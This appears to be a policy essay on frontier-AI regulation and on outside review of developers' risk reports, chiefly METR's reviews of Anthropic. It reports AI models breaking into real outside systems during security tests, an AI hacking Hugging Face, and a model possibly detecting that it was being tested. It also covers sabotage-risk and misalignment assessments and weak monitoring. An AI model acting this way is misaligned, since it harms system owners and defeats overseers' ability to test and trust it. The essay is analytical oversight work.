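The best-known company policies contain no such timelines. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, and the 2025 policies of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI describe thresholds but do not estimate when a model will reach them. Anthropic came closest in its Roadmap, but gave only an early date for the automation of research, without a probability. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028, but these dates are goals rather than the forecasts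 the Code calls for.

The AI Office could compare forecasts across companies and so learn things that no single company could. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 developers. Each would have to cover four compulsory risks, which makes 20 to 60 forecasts. Suppose 20 forecasts each gave a 10 per cent chance of crossing the next tier within a year, and six crossings occurred instead of the expected two. The chance of six or more would be about 1 per cent if the forecasts were independent. They aren't, because the same advance in training methods may speed up every company, but the result would still be good reason to distrust the next round of forecasts.

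That work would require staff. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, the chairs worried that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following the frontier of AI development and considering what it meant for the Office. They recommended creating a foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff. If the Office lacks people to question companies' forecasts, companies have little reason to prepare them carefully.

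### Pooling the forecasts

The signatories meet with the AI Office in a taskforce set up in February 2026, and in March they discussed pooling their forecasts anonymously. Companies worry that rivals will learn their plans. Pooling would let each of them, and perhaps the public, see what the industry as a whole expects without identifying which company made which forecast.

Pooling forecasts raises problems that the Code's text doesn't solve. Companies write their own tiers, so "tier 2 by 2028" may describe different abilities at different companies, and they would first need common definitions. The median forecast can also be much later than the earliest one. If five companies expect to cross a common threshold in 6, 18, 20, 24 and 30 months, the median is 20 months, but the first such model is expected in six. The earliest date is the most useful for preparing defences, but it is also the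 hardest to anonymise, since most people in the field could guess which company it came from. Measure 1.1 lets a company take joint estimates into account, but the company still has to estimate when it will have such a model itself.

At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed marginal-risk clauses, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released something unsafe. The AI Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE Project's account mentions no decision on pooling.

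That advice conflicts with the leeway OpenAI and Anthropic have kept to respond to careless rivals. Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition. A company could get much the same result by writing criteria that treat a risk as acceptable when other models already pose it, but the company would have to defend those criteria to the AI Office.

### What can the Commission enforce?

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under the Act, it can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

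Companies can be fined for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the Code alone. A signatory that left out its timelines would break its promise under the Code, and the Commission would then have to decide whether the company had met its legal duty to assess risk in some other way. An estimate that turns out to be wrong breaches neither the Code nor the Act. This is probably right, since companies that could be fined for honest errors would give the widest ranges they could.

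The enforcement powers also leave a gap before release. The Code covers development and internal use in principle, and calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life, but the first Model Report on a new model is due only when the model goes on the market. The company's staff might have been using it for months by then. Until that report, the AI Office would know about the model only from the section on future models in an older report.

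### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers internal use more directly. It came into force on 1 January 2026 and applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that explains how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, autonomous crime or escape from control.

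The largest change from the voluntary system is that companies must now comply with their own policies. A company that ignored its policy used to risk embarrassment, but now California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, SB 53 doesn't say where the thresholds should lie, and it doesn't require a company to forecast when it will cross one or to stop if it does, so a company can limit what it must comply with by promising less.

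Developers have responded by writing separate documents for the law, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. There are innocent reasons to separate the two, since a legal document has to cover particular topics in particular terms. But readers then need to check whether a promise in a company's safety policy also appears in the document that the state can enforce.

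SB 53's rule on false statements covers more than the framework. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A blog post or a Risk Report could therefore break the law even if it is unrelated to the statutory framework. The exception would protect a sincere forecast that turned out wrong, but it might not protect one if the company's own researchers had told its leaders that the forecast greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

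The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. The company must also send summaries of its assessments of internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the Office about. The public has no right to read the summaries, so they help only if someone at the Office can tell a good assessment from a bad one. Large developers must also review their frameworks every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

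A threshold based on the number of computing operations used in training is easy to check but soon goes out of date. SB 53 includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Anthropic counts the same way, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below the law's threshold of 10²⁶, so they are not frontier models under California law and need no transparency report at release. Anthropic would still need a framework as long as it had trained one larger model. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵, and the chairs of the safety chapter warned that within a few years it might cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

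Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties, but private lawyers have begun to cite the law in their own lawsuits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI, whose AI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The suit alleges a breach of California's computer-crime law and cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the AI acted autonomously.

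New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53 and removed that ban, the only provision that would have required a company to hold back a model. New York's law is still stricter than California's in some details. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, although California allows only 24 hours when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties, including those for false statements, can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services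 will oversee the developers.

### The White House in June 2026

The federal government has no comparable statute. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could give national security agencies access to the systems most capable of cyberattack up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that the arrangement was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Early access cannot replace a forecast of a system's risks, because a month is enough time to run serious tests and warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but not to build a new kind of safeguard.

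On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it was able to restore on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

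These weeks showed that the government could stop a model much faster than any of the laws above would allow. They also showed a drawback of acting without published rules, which is that a developer can't build safeguards in advance for a decision whose criteria it doesn't know. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still withholding details of the early-access framework in early November. Unpublished criteria also make it hard to rule out other motives for a decision. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) observed that the White House, despite its commitment to deregulation, had not hesitated to regulate Anthropic, which had resisted pressure to remove protections from its technology.

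### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump published the agreement as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

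The accord commits each company to internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, with staff who have enough power to keep models from breaking into systems. Each company must also have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to consider the internal and external auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them.

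The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

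Anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor, which is more than the White House commitments of 2023 allowed. The other requirements are looser, since the auditors have no deadline for finishing and a company can meet the standards deadline by setting very low standards. The standards could take effect on 31 January and the board committee could review compliance with them the same day.

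| | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | September 2026, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| Must companies estimate when they will cross the next threshold? | Yes, for every risk with tiers | No | No | No |
| Who sees the main documents | AI Office in full; public summaries where necessary | Public sees the framework; the state sees summaries on internal use | Public sees safety protocols; the state receives incident reports | Board committees see audit reports; companies announce a roadmap |
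| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Task force has told companies to report |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

### Is a voluntary agreement enough?

The main argument for the accord is that legislation can't keep up with the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made a House AI task force's recommendations obsolete, and that agreement in Congress was still hard to reach. A company can rewrite its controls in a week when a new danger appears. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, adds that developers need room to innovate in safety as well as in capability. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called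 the accord a start, and its text leaves open the possibility that its steps might later become law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered.

These arguments have some merit, and the accord brought in Meta, which had refused to sign the EU Code. But the claim about speed is weaker than it sounds. SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the accord, signed exactly a year later, will take as long to reach its first deadlines. SB 53 also avoids the danger of rules becoming obsolete, because it lets companies write their own frameworks and requires only that they publish and follow them.

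The most obvious objection to the accord is that nothing happens to a company that fails to keep it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", while Trump called it "morally binding". The task force used sterner language in October, when it told laboratories to report rogue behaviour by their models and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). After June, companies may well take such a warning seriously, but they would be responding to the administration's mood, which can change much faster than a statute.

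Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. The accord does nothing about the race, and none of its deadlines requires a company to slow down or to say what it expects its next model to be able to do.

The other serious objection is that, under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Companies in other industries also pay for their audits, but usually under laws that set professional standards and make auditors liable for bad work. An AI auditor who reported that a company's controls were inadequate would have no such protection from losing the contract. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a UK House of Commons committee addressed the need for independent verification of developers' safety claims.

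Government specialists could give a second opinion if they were free to. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, and the president has promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

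## Who checks the developers' risk assessments, and how much can they see?

Six companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, but METR, an outside organization, has been reviewing Anthropic's claims about risk for more than a year. It published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. Its staff agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time, though they often objected to the argument behind it, and they saw far more evidence than they could make public.

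### Four checks on one claim

Imagine that a company says its model can't replace a junior researcher, because it asked 20 of its researchers and they all said no.

In an internal review, colleagues who did not write the report look for flaws in its argument. They know the company's systems better than any outsider does, but they share its assumptions and are paid by it. In a procedural audit, an auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules. Here the auditor would confirm that the survey went out on time and that the right officers received the answers, but the survey could pass even if it proved nothing. In a substantive review, an expert asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and here would object that 20 people are too few. Even if 14 per cent of the company's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random 20 of them would all say no about one time in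 20. In independent testing, outsiders ignore the survey, give the model a junior researcher's work and see how much of it the model completes.

Anthropic requires colleagues to criticise every Risk Report before its leaders accept it, and an outside party to audit its main procedures about once a year. Full external review, which examines a report's substance, is mandatory only when the report covers a highly capable model (one past the automated-research threshold) and has significant redactions. Anthropic must then show the reviewers a version with few or no redactions, and must choose people with relevant expertise, reasons to be honest and no major conflicts of interest. These rules apply to reports rather than models, and METR has tested Anthropic's models before release under separate agreements.

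The two conditions make some sense, because any expert can review a fully published report without an invitation from Anthropic. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly decided that a model had not, the review most likely to reveal the mistake would not be required.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could prevent this circularity by requesting an external review, which it has been able to do for any model since April 2026. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust had not used its power to request a review for the August 2026 report. METR reviewed two parts of that report at Anthropic's invitation.

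Anthropic has also used Claude, the model family under assessment, as an internal reviewer. Its August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model can probably find contradictions in a 186-page document faster than a person can, but its approval is weak evidence that it can be trusted.

### The pilot of October 2025

METR's first review was part of a practice exercise by Anthropic. The company expected to need a full written argument about misalignment once its models became more dangerous, so it wrote one early, for a model it thought fairly safe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. They argued that the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not dependably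 hide what it had done, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They then examined nine routes to harm, such as sabotaging safety research or corrupting the training data of later models.

Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR both reviewed the draft. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff read the unredacted report, the internal team's draft review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a higher threshold for autonomy. They also interviewed key employees. METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of facts that the argument assumed and asked the company to confirm them. It had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

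Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions publicly. METR considered their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between commercial secrecy and openness, and whether any redacted passage affected its own disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarise one piece of redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than the previous generation. In the final version, Anthropic said it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, but did not publish the number.

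METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. Anthropic had taken Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, as evidence that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought the two were almost unrelated. It also thought that Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks if someone spent enough on it, for instance by running it 1,000 times and taking the most common answer, though this would be too impractical to change the conclusion. More seriously, METR thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal misaligned reasoning.

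An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new, because Anthropic had dealt with many of those in the draft. Bowman and colleagues also say the review led to substantial changes in their account of how harm could come about, and supported changes to training that make a model's reasoning easier to follow. But the process took a long time. The report, published on 28 October, described the risks as they had stood in summer and said little about models newer than Opus 4.

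### Reviewing the same text twice

In 2026 METR began to publish its reviews in pairs, one of the text it first received and one of the text after Anthropic's changes. It advised readers to rely on the first review. This is good practice, because a reader who sees only the corrected report can't tell how well the company argues without outside help.

The first pair, in March, concerned Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw an unredacted version dated 11 February and other internal material, and later a revised version dated 3 March, which it expected the public text to resemble. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also thought the alignment tests might have been less sensitive than Anthropic supposed, because the model may have detected that it was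 being tested. METR had noticed some mild misbehaviour that those tests missed, which made it think there might be more.

METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This limits what the review can do, because such evidence doesn't exist when a developer is first deciding whether to release a model.

The evidence was also weaker than anyone knew. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it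 in August, among transcripts that the search had missed and that staff were assembling for METR.

METR's March statement was still accurate because it was about public use. But an absence of known incidents is reassuring only to the extent that someone has looked for them, and in March nobody had looked very hard. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts and reports finding no other case as serious. The reviewer contributed mainly by asking for the files.

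In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. This was the harshest of the five reviews. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey that asked staff how they used the model. METR objected to the sample size, Anthropic's framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". The report dealt with full automation of research but neglected the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

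METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR was right to judge the conclusion separately from Anthropic's evidence for it. A company can reach the correct answer about a weak model by a bad method, and if nobody objects, it will use the same method on a stronger one.

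This review led to changes too. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the second of the two versions, and promised another review if later changes affected its opinion. An appendix to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the process and how the two versions differ.

### Four companies at once

A review of one company's report can't show whether its rivals are any better. Between February and May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers each company as a whole, rather than a particular model, from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to the most capable model it was using internally, including the model's raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how its staff used AI, how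 it monitored that use and how quickly its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what internal information it could disclose, and METR then wrote a single public report.

Unlike reviews tied to releases, reviews on a regular schedule also cover the months when only a company's staff are using a model. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

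The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made small corrections. But a company could withdraw from the exercise for any reason until it had approved its own disclosures, and readers would never have known that it had taken part. It could also remove or anonymise any internal information, and METR mentioned these changes only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

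METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it resisted. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons made the four-company review much less useful than it could have been, because a ranking might have embarrassed the weakest company into improving.

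### When outside tests run out

Independent testing should let a reviewer assess a model without relying on the company's account, but it requires tasks hard enough to show what the model cannot do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in the hope of quickly establishing the model's limits. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model could probably not carry out research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably by itself. But METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests alone, and would have needed to write more hard tasks.

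By September, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it was relying mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee who follows AI's contribution to research. It supplemented these with its own tests, run over ten business days. This was reasonable given the shortage of hard tasks, since Anthropic's benchmarks covered far more than METR could have run in that time. But it made the assessment closer to a review of the company's evidence than to an independent test, which a reader who saw METR's name beside the release could easily have missed.

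### The report of August 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

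The third change revised Anthropic's February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reported that Anthropic made the revision after discovering that for 11 months its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on conversations with contractors, about 133 million exchanges in all. The February assessment had therefore relied partly on a safeguard that was missing from those conversations. A reviewer who read the assessment closely could have found every step of the argument valid. Finding the gap would have required examining the system itself, which is closer to an auditor's job than a reviewer's. Neither of METR's two reviews of the August report covered the section on weapons.

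### The misalignment review

Anthropic's August argument about misalignment links three claims: that its models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. It gave four grounds for the last claim. It said that experience with earlier models and the alignment tests each made such a flaw unlikely, and that experiments with deliberately bad training and the particular training these models had received each made it somewhat unlikely.

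Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, depending on how much they overlap. Suppose the first reason leaves a 20 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, and each of two others would cut the odds by two-thirds. If those two are independent, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. If both come from the same tests and would fail in the same cases, only one counts, and the chance is about 8 per cent.

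Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

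The two sides thus agreed that July's models were safe but disagreed about why. The disagreement matters more, because a model's limitations provide less protection as it improves, while alignment or monitoring might keep working.

The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could question its inferences but not verify its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but did neither. METR made small clarifications in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions.

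### Just below two, or roughly two?

In November METR published its review of the section on automated research, together with a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold for automated research, which is meant as an early warning. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would meet that threshold.

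Anthropic and METR were looking at nearly the same numbers. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in that version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

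Anthropic argues that its best estimate was below the threshold of two and that any error probably made the estimate too high. METR argues that an estimate this uncertain and this close to the threshold can't show which side a company is on, and that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's larger investigation found that abilities were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If we treat that as a 90 per cent range around 1.97, the chance that the true figure is above two is about 48 per cent.

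METR's argument is stronger on this point, though Anthropic could have pointed out that a doubling alone does not meet Anthropic's threshold, which also depends on the cause of the speed-up and on where the trend is heading. METR thought AI probably caused most of the speed-up and found no bottleneck that would stop it, but it made those judgements in October, with several more months of data.

Cotra, who works at METR but was not writing on its behalf, read the investigation alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. METR's findings may have contributed to that decision, although the company gave other reasons. If METR was right about July, the August report covered a highly capable model. Because the report was redacted, Anthropic's policy may then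 have required a full external review, though by Anthropic's assessment none was needed.

For the larger investigation, Anthropic gave METR training metrics, scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff between 12 August and 29 October. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

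Anthropic's reason is serious, because a detailed account of how a laboratory doubled its pace would help others do the same and so spread the danger that the review was about. But this reason does not explain why the two versions of the August report differ. It is hard to see what a rival could have learned from the sentence admitting that the pace might already have doubled.

### How independent are the reviewers?

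METR's position has varied a good deal from one arrangement to the next.

| Arrangement | What METR could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company review, May 2026 | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and internal information | No veto over the public report, but silent exit and redaction of its own information |
| Testing of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days of access, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the result |
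| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Private report, internal metrics and interviews | Redaction of non-public information, used heavily |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Internal tools, offices and staff | No veto, and redaction only in categories fixed in advance |

A company's power to block a review can weaken the review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer has a reason to soften the text before sending it, and no redaction notice will record that. The 2026 reviews are blunt enough to suggest that METR mostly avoided this, but its remarks about the four-company exercise show that it felt some pressure even where no veto existed.

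The METR team embedded at Anthropic is the largest change so far. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun to give METR staff access much like that of employees. Six of them have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

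Such a team can see things that never reach a report. It can observe a model during training, follow a decision while people are still debating it, and ask the engineer who ran a test what went wrong the first time. It also has more time than ten business days, which is enough to run a set of tasks but hardly enough to discover that a safeguard has been off for 11 months.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that houses staff from AI laboratories. Gyges says the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff from auditing Anthropic. He also thinks METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

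The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor, and the regulator can give the bank orders. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, and METR can only publish. Still, Anthropic would find it awkward to end an arrangement it had announced so publicly, whereas the four companies could withdraw silently in spring.

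There are also too many transcripts for people to read them all. If six people each read 100 transcripts a day for 250 working days, they would get through 150,000 in a year, or about 0.03 per cent of those in Anthropic's widened search. So they will have to rely on automated searches, and quite possibly on Anthropic's models to run them.

However, METR has reported findings that a reviewer beholden to the developers would not. Its staff had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, but they reported a great deal of it a few weeks before the company hoped to sell shares to the public.

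METR tested Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so money is a less pressing problem for it than for some other evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and with the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the partnership, but part of its business is helping companies adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR if a leading model is found unsafe to use. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding evaluators, and no standard for what they should see or how they should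 report it.

Anthropic also picks its reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. METR evidently was not a lenient choice, but a company that picks its own reviewers could pass over difficult ones when it awards the next contract. A common fund, or a public body that assigned reviewers to companies, would remove that risk, though either would need rules that nobody has written.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts whether it makes sense to talk about auditing yet. An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to test it. Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled method for measuring it, so "verification" is largely one group judging another group's judgement. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that many people can debate it and standards can develop. Anthropic replies,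 in effect, that publishing some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors, and that the best substitute for publication is a trusted reader inside the company.

The dispute is over how much readers can learn from a conclusion without seeing its evidence. METR reports that Anthropic's research has roughly doubled in pace. Outsiders can use that figure, but finding an error in it would take a second team with the same access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody has yet repeated any of METR's reviews, and nobody outside Anthropic can do so where the evidence is redacted.

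### What staff know

Reviewers mostly see what they are shown or think to ask for. An employee may know that a test failed twice before the reported run, that a manager asked for softer wording, or that a safeguard described in the report does not cover one group of users. The documents may give a reviewer no reason to ask about any of these.

METR sought this kind of knowledge during the 2025 pilot by asking Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the sabotage report or the documents behind it, such as the system card for Opus 4. The question was a good one, but Anthropic was the wrong party to ask, because a company can report only the complaints that reached it. The employees with the most to say may be those who trusted the internal channel least.

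Anthropic has since published its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and on protecting those who report them from retaliation. An internal channel can fix a fault within days, and staff can use it without exposing trade secrets. However, the public will usually hear of a complaint only if the company chooses to mention it. The embedded METR team may give worried staff another route, since they can now raise a concern in person with someone who is free to publish an assessment of it. Such a conversation carries no legal protection of its own.

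California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the act. This covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Because the act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, an employee who knows that a published assessment left out contrary evidence can report a specific breach.

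Most staff see only one part of a large company, and those who hold shares have a reason to keep quiet when a stock-market listing is near. The law protects only employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, so a contractor who noticed that the biological-weapons filters were off, or a visiting METR researcher, would have to look elsewhere for protection.

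## Have developers kept their earlier pledges?

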